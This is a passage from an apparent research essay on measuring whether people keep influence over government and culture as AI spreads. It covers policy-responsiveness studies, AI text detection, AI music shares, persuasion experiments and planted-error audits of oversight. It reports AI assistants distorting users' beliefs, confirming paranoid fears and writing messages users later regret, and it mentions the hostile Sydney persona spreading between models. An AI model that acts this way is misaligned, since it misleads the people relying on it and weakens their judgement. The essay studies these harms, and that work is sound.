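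Enns simulated 1,000 datasets in which poor and affluent people's preferences had equal weight. Gilens's method typically gave an effect of −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, almost the same as the 0.02 and 0.46 it gave for the real data. Studies that applied this method to men and women had found that women's preferences had no effect on policy or a negative effect, which is hard to believe because women make up more than half of the electorate.

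This does not prove that the poor had influence. In the table, A and C have equal support among the affluent, but C is less likely to pass even though three times as many poor people want it. Someone could reasonably conclude that only the affluent had influence. Enns's simulations give both groups equal weight, but they similarly make policies more likely to pass if the affluent like them more than the poor do, because that pattern exists in the real data.

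Enns doubts that this pattern is an advantage for the affluent, because it also applies to policies that most of them oppose. In 1986, for example, 17% of the affluent and 6% of the poor supported a cut to Medicare, the US health programme for older people. The other 83% of the affluent had little reason to want the cut to be more likely to pass. In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated…”?*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) accepts the point about method but is not convinced that it changes the political conclusion much.

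Enns's most useful finding may be that the corrected method still showed influence for both income groups when only one had any in the simulations. These data therefore cannot show which income group the government follows. They do show that policy tends to follow the public as a whole, about as closely as it follows business groups.

They also reveal little about the very rich. An American family at the 90th percentile earned about $155,000 in 2022, which Enns compares to the income of two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California. If billionaires had most of the influence, a survey of people at that income would not detect it.

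*The Rich Have a Slight Edge* (Persson and Sundell, 2023) compared opinion with policy on about 3,000 proposals in Europe and found a small advantage for the rich. According to PoliticsHome's *The professor will see you now*, the differences between countries were larger than those between rich and poor within them. Inequality, campaign finance rules, union membership and turnout did not explain the differences between countries. The union result counts against the view that workers' leverage makes governments responsive, although membership is only a rough guide to whether a union could win a strike.

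### Getting what you want by coincidence

Enns uses the term *coincidental representation* for cases where people get the policy they want because someone with influence wants it too. Suppose the residents of a town want a new power station, and so does an AI company that plans to build a data centre there. The government approves it. The record would look the same whether officials had listened only to the residents or only to the company. The difference would appear only when the two wanted different things, for example if a shortage forced the government to decide whose electricity to cut off.

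Enns argued in 2015 that middle-income Americans do not rebel against their politicians because policy usually matches their preferences anyway. Gilens, in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, replied that the affluent were twice as likely to get the policies they strongly favoured. Enns (2015), in *Reconsidering the Middle*, answered that this comparison covered only 5.1% of the policies. Equal treatment would have changed about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004. This is good evidence that the middle was served almost as well as the affluent, but not that it had a say, because the difference would still be about 20 outcomes if officials had never considered the middle at all.

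The distinction would matter more if AI companies or AI-run ministries gained influence. If they favored roughly the same policies as voters, a study of responsiveness would give voters a high score. The score would also rise if voters came to want whatever the government was already planning.

Survey questions miss some disagreements too, because pollsters mostly ask about proposals already under discussion. One reader of Gelman's post suspects that a policy comes under discussion only if some of the richest 1% support it. If so, the surveys would leave out policies that the richest all oppose and everyone else supports.

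Another reader suggests studying referendums, especially in Switzerland, where voters can overturn laws that parliament has passed. When they do, the vote has clearly changed the outcome, so referendums are better evidence of influence than a match between opinion and policy. They don't capture all of that influence, since parliament may drop a bill it expects voters to reject. Organised interests also start many referendums, so a victory at the polls may partly reflect who could afford a campaign.

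A decline in responsiveness would also take years to detect. Researchers have to wait four years to see whether each proposal is adopted, and informative cases are rare. In the American data, only about three or four proposals a year were favoured by a majority of the middle and opposed by a majority of the affluent, and roughly one of those passed. If the middle's success rate halved, one would pass every two years, and it could take more than a decade to be confident that the drop was not due to chance.

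### Taxes on work

Other proposed figures measure how much a government needs its citizens, a need that could change before its policies do. One is the share of revenue from taxes on work. It would fall if AI systems came to generate much of the state's revenue, as Kulveit and colleagues think they could.

Individual income taxes made up about half of US federal revenue in the 2024 fiscal year and payroll taxes about a third, according to the Congressional Budget Office. Payroll taxes are taxes on work, but people also pay income tax on dividends and on profits from selling shares. A surge in AI companies' share prices could therefore raise income tax revenue and make the government look more dependent on workers than it is.

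The share of revenue that comes from taxes on work can also mislead if the government does not tax AI. In the hypothetical economy where wages fall from 60 to 30 and capital income rises from 40 to 270, suppose the government takes 30% of wages and 15% of capital income. Taxes on work then fall from 75% of revenue to 18%. If the government had never taxed capital income, taxes on work would stay at 100% of revenue even as total revenue halved. Total revenue therefore has to be reported alongside the share.

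It would also help to know how many taxpayers supply most of the government's revenue. Governments collect most taxes without force because millions of people comply, and forcing them all to pay if they refused would be very difficult. If twenty AI companies paid 80% of all taxes, the government would have to keep only those twenty cooperative. The leverage that taxpayers now share would belong to the companies' owners, or to whoever controlled their AI systems.

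Even a large fall in the share would be only a warning about incentives. It would not prove that citizens had lost influence, because low taxes seem to explain only a modest part of oil's effect on democracy.

### Police and soldiers

Police and soldiers can restrain a government by refusing orders or, as Kulveit and colleagues add, by standing aside while others overthrow it. Both checks depend on the government needing a lot of people.

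Headcounts are easy to find but hard to interpret. The United States had about 2.1 million active-duty military personnel in 1989 and has about 1.3 million now. Most of the drop came soon after the end of the Cold War and had nothing to do with AI. A government could also automate its army and keep the soldiers on the payroll, so they would lose their leverage while the headcount stayed the same.

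The number of people a government needs for a particular task would be more informative. For example, if 500 officers in a police force of 10,000 would obey an order to attack a peaceful crowd, the government could not carry out an attack that takes 1,000 officers. But if the attack takes only 20 people to direct a fleet of drones, the government could choose them from the 500. The other 9,500 officers would still refuse, but their refusal would no longer prevent the attack.

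Governments publish how many people they employ, but they have good reasons not to publish how few people could run a base or put down a riot. Parliamentary committees could ask for these numbers in private. Outsiders would have to estimate them from exercises, equipment purchases and staff shortages.

The number of protests is a worse measure, because a low number could mean either that people were content or that the government had prevented protests. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance to help governments predict unrest and stop it before it starts.

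### The length of laws

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the complexity of legislation to see whether people can still understand it. One simple measure of complexity is length, but the law was growing long before AI systems could draft usable laws. The US Code of Federal Regulations grew from about 71,000 pages in 1975 to about 186,000 in 2019, and no citizen could have read all of it in either year. Further growth would therefore be weak evidence of a new loss of influence.

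A longer law can even give people more influence than a shorter one. A law that lists exactly who qualifies for a disability benefit might take forty pages, and an applicant could use it to show that an official had made a mistake. A one-sentence law telling the ministry's AI system to pay whoever deserves support would give the applicant no specific criteria to cite.

A direct test would be better. Researchers could give ordinary people realistic problems, such as a landlord who keeps a deposit, and record how many work out their rights correctly. Repeating the test while letting people use an AI assistant would also show how far they depend on one. A country where 80% succeed with the assistant and 10% without it might serve its citizens well, but they would struggle to challenge a government that controlled the assistant.

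### AI in lawmaking and the courts

In 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed a law about stolen water meters without knowing that ChatGPT had written it. The councillor who proposed it revealed this afterwards. A count of AI-drafted laws would include this law, even though a councillor chose the subject and the council voted for the text. The count would leave out a law that people wrote by hand after an AI system had persuaded them it was necessary.

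There seems to be no comparable international count of the laws AI systems have drafted or the court cases they have decided. Such a count would be difficult to make because lawmakers may not know that AI drafted a law, as happened with the Porto Alegre council. Even a complete count of court cases would miss the many decisions made outside court. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that AI models already act somewhat like judges whenever they interpret general rules and choose between possible actions. If a benefits system rejects a claim and the claimant never goes to court, the system's decision may be final.

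Legislatures could record which parts of a bill came from an AI system and how much of that text members changed. Courts could record how often judges depart from an AI system's draft and how often appeals succeed. A court could also test its judges by occasionally giving them a draft with a serious mistake, and correct the mistake before it affected anyone.

### Submissions to public consultations

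Many governments invite comments before they change a rule, but machines can flood these consultations. When the US Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its rules on equal treatment of internet traffic in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. One college student had used software to submit about 7.7 million.

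Those comments came from fairly simple programs, and investigators could trace many of them. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a Harvard student, used an early language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. They made up more than half of all the comments the government received, and people who tried to tell them from human comments did no better than chance. Weiss then told the government which ones to remove. Today's models write far better, so any current count of machine-written comments is likely too low, and there seems to be no reliable national figure.

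Even a reliable count of machine-written comments would not measure human influence. A nurse who has never written to a ministry might gain influence by using AI to turn her experience into a clear objection that persuades the ministry to change a rule. Ten thousand machine-written comments from invented nurses could reduce real nurses' influence by leading officials to ignore all the comments, including the real ones.

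It would be more useful to compare the draft rule with the final one and see whether the changes match what verified people asked for. If an AI system summarises the comments for officials, auditors could also add or remove some comments and check whether the summary changes.

### AI-made election advertisements

Campaigns and their supporters spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the November 2026 US elections, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to a count that Nieman Lab reported. This increase in the use of AI does not show that voters lost influence.

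The figure covers the cost of showing the advertisements, so a campaign that spent $1 million on airtime for a video might add the full $1 million to the total even if AI made only the wheat field in the background. Fortune reported that uses ranged from replacements for stock footage to a fabricated monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas. The monologue might have changed votes if viewers thought it was real, but the wheat field probably didn't. Cheap video could also give voters more choice by helping candidates with little money reach them.

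To find out whether voters lost influence, researchers would have to show the advertisements to some people and not to others, then ask both groups what the candidates had said and how they planned to vote. If people who saw the fabricated monologue believed it and changed their vote, they would have been less able to use that vote to get what they wanted. Researchers can use spending figures to decide where to look, but they would still need this comparison.

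### Which figures would move first?

Suppose that AI gradually allowed a government to manage without most of its workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Figures for the use of AI in advertisements, consultations and paperwork would rise first, and some are already rising. But they would probably rise just as fast in a country whose government still needed its citizens, so they would be early but weak evidence of this change.

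The first good evidence would probably be a fall in the number of people needed for particular tasks, such as guarding a prison or collecting a tax. That number could drop within months of a new system being introduced. Total staff numbers would fall more slowly, since governments tend to avoid mass dismissals and wait for people to retire. The share of revenue from taxes on work could change later still, because wages can keep rising through much of automation. A change in responsiveness would probably appear last, because elections would continue, politicians would still want to win them, and researchers would need years of data to detect it.

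If leaders plan ahead, a government's responsiveness to people could fall before any measure of its dependence on them does. A government that expected to have automated police in three years might stop making concessions to protesters now, while it still depended on human officers. Recruitment targets and equipment orders might give some warning, because they show how many people a government expects to need in the future.

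## How can human influence over culture and belief be measured?

Studies of policy responsiveness take people's wants as given, but people get many of their wants from schools, news, friends and entertainment. Suppose 70% of voters oppose a surveillance law and 30% support it. Over a year, AI-made news stories persuade half of the opponents to support the law, and parliament then passes it with 65% of voters in favor. A responsiveness study would count this as a success for the public, even if the stories were false.

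### Power over what people want

The political theorist Steven Lukes described three dimensions of power in 1974. The first is winning an open disagreement, which Dahl's measure records. The second is controlling the agenda. The third is shaping what people want so that they never disagree. A factory owner could defeat a clean-air law in a vote, keep the council from discussing it, or teach the town to see smoke as a sign of prosperity.

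The third dimension is hard to prove because people who don't complain may be content. Lukes drew on the political scientist Matthew Crenson's comparison of two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. Both had dirty air, but East Chicago acted against it in 1949 and Gary did not until 1962. Gary depended on one company, U.S. Steel, whose reputation for power was enough to discourage action. The comparison suggests what Gary might have done without that company. Whether the company changed what people wanted is less clear, since some residents may have wanted clean air but thought it pointless to ask. A similar comparison for AI would need a population that AI has barely reached, and such populations are becoming rare.

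Culture always shapes what people want. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the modern Western idea that individual freedom is central to a good life would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many past cultures. A measure that treated every influence on people's wants as a loss would also count the influence of parents and teachers as a loss. The questions that help with adaptive preferences apply here too, and researchers could also ask whether people would keep a belief if they knew how they came to hold it.

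### Does control of money bring control of culture?

Davidson thinks that people will probably keep their influence over culture if they have much more money than AI systems. People would own the systems that produce songs and news, and they would prefer to pay for AI that is good for them.

Kulveit replies that this treats consumers' preferences as fixed, when culture largely creates them. His example is anonymous social media accounts run by people in India and Pakistan. These people have almost no economic power, but he thinks they influence right-wing debate in the United States and even Elon Musk's opinions. Davidson answers that AI systems, unlike those people, would have human owners. This is true, but one of Kulveit's co-authors points out that humans already produce clickbait for money. A company that made it with AI would also have human shareholders, and they might never look at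 what it published.

Another participant in the debate suggests that competition could protect people even if 99% of the money for AI-made content came from groups that wanted AI to have more power. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, despite his hostility to it, because hardly anyone on its own side was as witty. If AI made witty writing easy to produce, the remaining 1% might be enough to fund equally entertaining work, and people could choose it if they found it more appealing.

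That argument assumes people can find the alternative. It also implies that AI's share of production is a poor measure of its influence, because people might spend most of their time on a small part of what exists.

### How much text does AI write?

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) give the most careful estimate of how much of the web contains AI text, in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from a public archive, covering January 2019 to August 2026, and estimated that AI had written or edited text on about 24% of pages in the latest snapshot. That share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since.

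AI text is less common on more central sites, as ranked by PageRank, a score that depends on how many other important sites link to a site. It appeared on 11.6% of pages on the most central sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% of pages on the least central, such as those of dog-walking services and roofing contractors. About 6% of pages on .gov and .edu sites had AI text, compared with 29.5% on .com sites.

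PageRank also allows a rough estimate of exposure, because it corresponds to the time a reader following links at random would spend on each site. Over the whole period, the most central sites had about 4% of the pages but 30% of this reader's time. With those weights, the reader would find AI text on between 16% and 21% of pages in August 2026, instead of 24%. Real readers don't follow links at random, though, and much of what they read is in apps and private messages that the archive doesn't cover.

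*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages in July 2026, far below the 32.8% that Visokay and colleagues estimated for pages only in English a month later. Both teams used the same archive and main detector, Open Pangram. But Bestvater and colleagues counted only the pages it flagged, without adding an estimate of those it missed. They also seem to have used a stricter setting, since the detector flagged only about 1% of .com pages from before ChatGPT.

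Bestvater and colleagues' figure rises to over a third for pages published after ChatGPT's release. This describes new writing better than the 10% does, but Pew Research Center, where they work, says that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date and that those pages may not be typical.

### How detectors work and how often they are wrong

Open Pangram learned from examples of human and AI writing. Visokay and colleagues also used a detector called Binoculars on English pages, which looks at how predictable a text is to language models. Both make two kinds of mistake. They flag some human writing, and they miss some AI writing. If we know how often each happens, we can correct the total:

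true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose 240 of 1,000 English pages contain AI text. In one test, Open Pangram caught 72% of AI-written English texts, and it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, nearly all of which must be human-written. At those rates, it would flag 173 of the AI pages and 34 of the human ones, for a total of 207, or 20.7%. The formula corrects this flagged share to the actual 24%. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version that lets the error rates vary with language, length and type of site.

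The correction works for totals but not for individual pages. In the example, a person wrote about one in six of the flagged pages. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI.

Outside English, the errors are much larger. Open Pangram caught only 36% of AI texts in a multilingual test, and more than half of the non-English pages in the sample were in languages no test covered. The AI texts in that test came from models from around 2023, so if newer models are harder to detect, the true share of AI text is higher than the estimate. Pangram 4, a newer commercial version, is more accurate. It flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022 and caught 71% of the non-English AI texts, but running it on millions of pages is expensive.

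AI detectors can disagree about text that people write with an AI system's help. Open Pangram flagged 94% of such texts and Binoculars flagged 34%, so the two detectors would give very different figures for a country where most people write this way.

Asking authors whether they used AI is no substitute for running a detector. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) examined 7,251 medical articles and found AI-generated text in 195 of them. Only six of those 195 included a disclosure of AI use. The detector did not flag another nine articles that did disclose it, perhaps because AI wrote little of the text.

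Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would show only whether a person or an AI system chose the words. If an AI system persuaded someone of a view and they then wrote a text expressing it themselves, the detector would miss the AI's influence. Counts of AI-drafted laws have the same limitation.

### Music, video and recommendations

Music offers the clearest comparison between what AI makes and what people consume. The streaming service Deezer received nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in October 2026, according to its *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026). Earlier figures are in Music Business Worldwide's *Nearly a third of all tracks uploaded to Deezer*, Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* and Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026).

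| Date | AI tracks per day | Share of new tracks | Share of streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Over 30,000 | 28% | About 0.5% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 1–3% |
| April 2026 | Almost 75,000 | 44% | 1–3% |
| October 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days | 1–3% |

The fourth column suggests that people hardly listen to AI music, although the third column alone might suggest that AI was taking over. Even the fourth overstates how much people listen to it, because Deezer found that up to 85% of streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8% of all streams. If that still holds, people listening to AI tracks may account for only 0.15% to 0.45% of streams.

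But these low figures don't show that people dislike AI music, because Deezer keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, which makes its users less likely to come across them. A service that promoted AI tracks might report a much higher share with the same listeners. The figures also come from Deezer's own detector, which it sells to other companies, and they leave out tracks that are only partly AI-made. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter as Survey Finds User Demand* (2026) reports that, according to Deezer's chief executive, those tracks remain harder to detect.

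People are often unaware of the AI-generated content they encounter, so asking them how much AI music they hear would probably produce an underestimate. In a survey of eight countries by Deezer (2026) and the polling company Ipsos, 74% of streaming users thought that their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. But nearly 57% of the 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October had at least one such track. The comparison is imperfect because these are different groups of people, and one track in a library of 500 is a small part of anyone's listening.

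There seems to be no estimate for video as good as the ones for web text. Counting uploads would have the same weakness as in music, since a million AI-made clips that nobody watches matter less than one that ten million people see. Platforms know how long people watch each video, so they could report the share of viewing time spent on AI-made videos.

The share of listening or viewing that starts with a recommendation is one measure of recommendation systems' influence, though it overstates that influence if people would have found the same songs anyway. Comparing services would help. If the same AI tracks were popular on a service that recommended them but ignored by listeners on Deezer, the difference would give some idea of how recommendations affect what people listen to.

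Experiments are better still. Around the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual algorithmic one for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes hardly changed. This is good evidence against the algorithm having a large, quick effect on individual users' politics. It is weaker evidence about slower effects on culture, because changing one reader's feed does not change what human creators produce, and Kulveit and colleagues note that those creators already cater to the quirks of recommendation systems.

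### AI phrasing in human speech and writing

AI models use some words and constructions more often than people do, so researchers can track how these spread through the language. Bestvater and colleagues compared web pages from 2026 with pages from 2023. Em dashes had become about twice as common, as had a group of words typical of AI models, such as "delve" and "tapestry". Comparisons of the form "it's not just X, it's Y" had nearly tripled.

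The timing makes the vocabulary figure less convincing. The favoured words rose from 12 to 26 per 10,000 between early 2023 and early 2024 and have stayed at about that level since, even though the share of .com pages with signs of AI authorship rose from about 4% to 9% over the next two years. The early rise may partly reflect the first sample, which included only pages published in the few months since ChatGPT's release. Developers may also have trained newer models to avoid words that had become notorious. Em dash use tracks the growth of AI writing more closely, as most of its increase came after 2024.

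These counts also mix AI-written pages with pages by people who have picked up the habits of AI models. Speech should separate the two, especially in unscripted conversation, since people usually choose their own words when they talk. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development found that "delve" and several similar words became more common in academic talks on YouTube after ChatGPT's release, but some speakers read from scripts. *Who's in Charge?* cites an analysis suggesting that British members of parliament use AI to help write their speeches, in which case an AI phrase spoken in parliament may come straight from a model.

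The word "delve" is useful to track because its spread shows that something has passed from AI models to people, though people who start saying it don't lose any influence that matters. Opinions might spread the same way, but they are much harder to trace because people hold most of them for many other reasons too.

Some material could also spread between AI models with little help from people. Kulveit and colleagues describe Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Conversations that users posted and newspaper articles about Sydney ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of instructions can now make other companies' models behave similarly. The harm has been small, but measuring the shares of text or music would not reveal this kind of transmission. Researchers could look for it by testing whether unrelated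 models reproduce the same character or story.

### Close relationships with AI

An AI companion can offer affection and patience at any hour, which few friends can. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to draw people towards AI partners, advisers and therapists. The number of people with such relationships is a possible indicator of AI's influence over belief, since people often change their minds because of someone they trust.

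Estimates of how many people have relationships with AI depend on what counts as a relationship. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion, but only about a third had used one for social interaction or relationships. Presumably even fewer would call one a close friend.

The number of relationships is also a poor measure of influence. A widower who chats with an AI system every evening may become less lonely without changing any of his opinions. AI companions differ from human friends in that one company can change millions of them with a single update. Surveys should therefore ask whether people have anyone else to turn to before a big decision. *Who's in Charge?* found that most people who relied heavily on an AI assistant still had some other support, but about a quarter had lost or rejected it.

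### Conversations that could distort beliefs and choices

*Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, is the largest study of what happens in such conversations. It introduces the term *situational disempowerment*. A person is situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

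The paper's example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince them that the forest is worthless scrub when it contains endangered species. It might pressure them into ranking economic growth above nature, a ranking they don't really believe in. Or they might ask it to write their comment to the planners and get one that doesn't express their view.

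The study is about whether people's wants and choices are their own, so it comes close to Lukes's third dimension of power. This is different from whether people have influence. A person with accurate beliefs who comments sincerely may have no effect on the planners, while someone misled by an AI system may cast the deciding vote.

A transcript rarely reveals a person's real values, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They distinguished three kinds:

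- **Reality distortion**, when the assistant could give someone false beliefs. In severe cases, it confirmed users' fears that relatives or intelligence services were conspiring against them.
- **Value judgement distortion**, when someone hands moral judgements to the assistant, for instance by asking whether their partner is a bad person and accepting the verdict.
- **Action distortion**, when someone hands over actions that depend on their values. Some users sent romantic messages that the assistant had written word for word, and came back for the next one.

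The researchers also recorded four conditions that might make these more likely: the user treats the assistant as an authority, is emotionally attached to it, depends on it, or is vulnerable, for example because of a personal crisis.

The sample was about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model removed those with no apparent relevance, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each kind of distortion and each condition as absent, mild, moderate or severe. To protect privacy, people saw only summaries of groups of similar conversations.

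Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. About one in 300 showed severe vulnerability. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.

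The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user regretting a message they had sent. They found such signs for reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and for action distortion in 0.018%, but none for value judgement distortion. These rates are probably underestimates, because people who regret following advice don't always return to say so, and people with false beliefs usually don't know they are false.

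#### How reliable are the rates?

The researchers compared Opus 4.5's ratings with human ratings of 50 conversations. The ratings matched 74% of the time and were within one level of each other 96% of the time. That agreement is reasonable for finding broad patterns but cannot establish the rate of severe cases, reported as 0.076% of conversations. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, a test on 50 conversations would almost certainly miss the problem, yet those mistakes would amount to 0.05% of all conversations, most of the reported rate. The first filter causes undercounting because it removes about 12% of conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. The researchers warn against treating the rates as precise.

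A rate per conversation also doesn't show how many people are affected. If every conversation had the same 0.076% chance of severe reality distortion, someone who had 500 conversations a year would have about a 32% chance of experiencing it at least once that year. But if a few troubled users accounted for most of the severe cases, almost everyone else would have none.

#### Trend and user ratings

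The researchers studied change over time using more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common, rising sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. It also rose within high-risk topics, so a shift towards those topics cannot fully explain the increase. However, the people who gave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss their problems. The increase is therefore only weak evidence that Claude itself became more harmful, but it is a reason to keep measuring.

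Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to the average conversation, for all three kinds. Ratings were also above average where there were signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs, but well below average where users had acted against their values, often because they already regretted it. Approval is therefore a poor test of whether an assistant leaves people's judgement intact, and training on it could reward the behaviour that builds reliance in Oberman's model. In a separate test, however, a model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training neither clearly encouraged nor discouraged such responses.

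The study analyzed each conversation separately, so it cannot show whether a user still held a belief a month later, asked a friend for a second opinion, or sent the message. It also covers only Claude, and other assistants may behave differently and attract different users.

### Do opinions stay changed?

Experiments can measure how long AI's influence on beliefs lasts by questioning people again weeks or months after they talk to a model. Thomas Costello and colleagues asked 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to discuss it with an AI model that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as strong two months later. In later experiments on political issues in Britain, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that less than half of the effect remained after a month. How much of the change lasts seems to depend on the subject.

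The lasting change in belief in Costello's experiment was not necessarily a loss, because participants heard evidence against a false belief, which most people would want to hear. An equally lasting change would be worrying if the arguments were false or if one company had chosen the conclusion for everyone. A measure of persuasion therefore also has to record whether the claims were true and whether people heard the other side.

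Most people who consult an AI assistant aren't there to debate, and may not notice that its answers favour one view. *Who's in Charge?* cites an experiment in which a model that favoured one side shifted what people wrote with its help towards that side. It also cites two randomised trials of longer-term use, neither of which found clear lasting benefits for well-being. In one of them, people readily followed personal advice from AI, so AI may influence what people do as well as their opinions.

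Developers could study how a model affects people's opinions in ordinary use. They often give different versions of a model to different groups of users before choosing one. With the users' consent, they could ask each group about the same public issues before the trial and again six months later. If the groups' opinions had moved apart, the difference between versions would be the likely cause.

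## Can these measures tell useful delegation from loss of influence?

Most of the proposed measures track how much people use AI, but using AI can give someone more influence or less. David Krueger, one of Kulveit's co-authors, raised this objection in *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a short forum post from December 2025. He points out that if everyone used AI to write all their code, they would not necessarily lose any influence that matters, and many would be glad of the help.

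Two benefits offices could both report that an AI system drafts 95% of their decisions, even though their caseworkers have very different amounts of influence. In one, the caseworkers use the time they save to visit claimants, reopen doubtful cases and rewrite rules that produce unfair results. In the other, they click "approve" all day and the software supplier writes the rules.

Krueger suggests supplementing such figures with interviews, and with evidence on whether people can predict what the system will do, whether they say they have lost power, and whether they approve its decisions without checking them.

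### Prediction and self-report

A caseworker who can predict how the system will treat a claim can warn the claimant or object to the rule in advance. Researchers could test this ability to predict by hiding the system's decisions and asking caseworkers to guess them. The scores need a baseline, because if the system approves 90% of claims, someone who always guesses "approve" will be right 90% of the time. A caseworker who scores 91% may therefore understand very little about the system.

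Krueger compares an artist who can realise a particular vision with someone who prompts an AI system and picks from the results. A commenter on the post adds that a pianist knows what each key will do, whereas someone who edits sound waves directly could in theory make any sound but would struggle to compose anything.

People can still predict a system without controlling it, as a prisoner may know when the guards will lock the door. They can also benefit from a system they can't predict, such as one that finds a treatment their doctor never considered. The test is therefore most useful for systems that people are supposed to steer.

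Self-reports are easy to collect, but a lack of complaints is only weak evidence that people still have influence. Benjamin Boudreaux of RAND warns that losing agency might feel like convenience or relief, and Claude's users gave above-average ratings to conversations that could have distorted their beliefs. Complaints are more convincing. If half of a ministry's staff say they can no longer change anything, someone should investigate. Specific questions would help, such as when someone last overruled the system and what happened next.

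### Override rates and planted errors

RAND suggests tracking the override rate, but careful reviewers with a good system can have the same rate as careless reviewers with a bad one.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommendations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong recommendations that people override | 20 | 20 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Errors that go through | 0 | 180 |

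Krueger proposes sending reviewers examples that they should flag and seeing whether they do. If an auditor planted 50 errors in each office's queue, Office A's reviewers would catch all 50 and Office B's would catch about five. If people never override a correct recommendation, the auditor can also estimate how often the system is wrong:

error rate = override rate / catch rate

This gives 2% for Office A and 20% for Office B. But 50 planted errors are too few for a precise estimate. If reviewers catch five of them, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 3% to 22%, which puts the system's error rate between 9% and 60%. With 500 planted errors and 50 caught, the error rate would be between roughly 15% and 27%.

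The planted errors should also be about as hard to notice as real ones. If they are easier, the auditor will overestimate how many errors reviewers catch and underestimate how many the system makes. Some of the planted errors should be omissions. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes following wrong advice from failing to act because the AI system gave no prompt. An auditor could remove an urgent claim from a caseworker's list, see whether anyone asks about it, and restore it before the claimant is harmed.

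The override rate depends on when overrides are counted. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a finding that programmers may readily accept AI suggestions at first but eventually keep only 52% of them. A count at acceptance would miss the later changes.

### How readily people accept wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept what an automated system recommends and to discount evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured this bias with planted errors. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20%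 when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82% to 46%.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made 560 assessments of tissue samples with AI advice. In 67 of them, the experts changed their judgement to agree with the AI system. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38. The 38 harmful changes were about 7% of all assessments, a figure that is not directly comparable with the radiologists' results, which cover only cases where the advice was wrong. A count of how often people defer is hard to interpret because it includes both helpful and harmful changes.

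Small changes to a task can affect how much people check an AI's output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. An office that required written reasons for overrides but not for approvals might therefore lower its override rate without improving its AI system. Having the system explain its advice is not a reliable remedy because, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

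Other evidence is more reassuring. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four involved experts doing tasks that resembled their own work, while several of the nine used online workers with little reason to be careful. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, doctors who had the chatbot's help wrote notes almost indistinguishable from those of doctors who didn't. This is good evidence that the doctors were not simply copying the chatbot, though it doesn't show what they would have done if it had been badly wrong.

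These results vary so much that a ministry can't assume its staff will behave like the people in any of these studies, so it has to test its staff on their own work.

### Errors that people find but nobody fixes

Another commenter on Krueger's post objects that planted errors test only part of human oversight. Auditors tend to plant the kinds of error they expect, and an institution may fail to act on errors its staff have found. It might fear legal liability if it admits a mistake, or respond too slowly.

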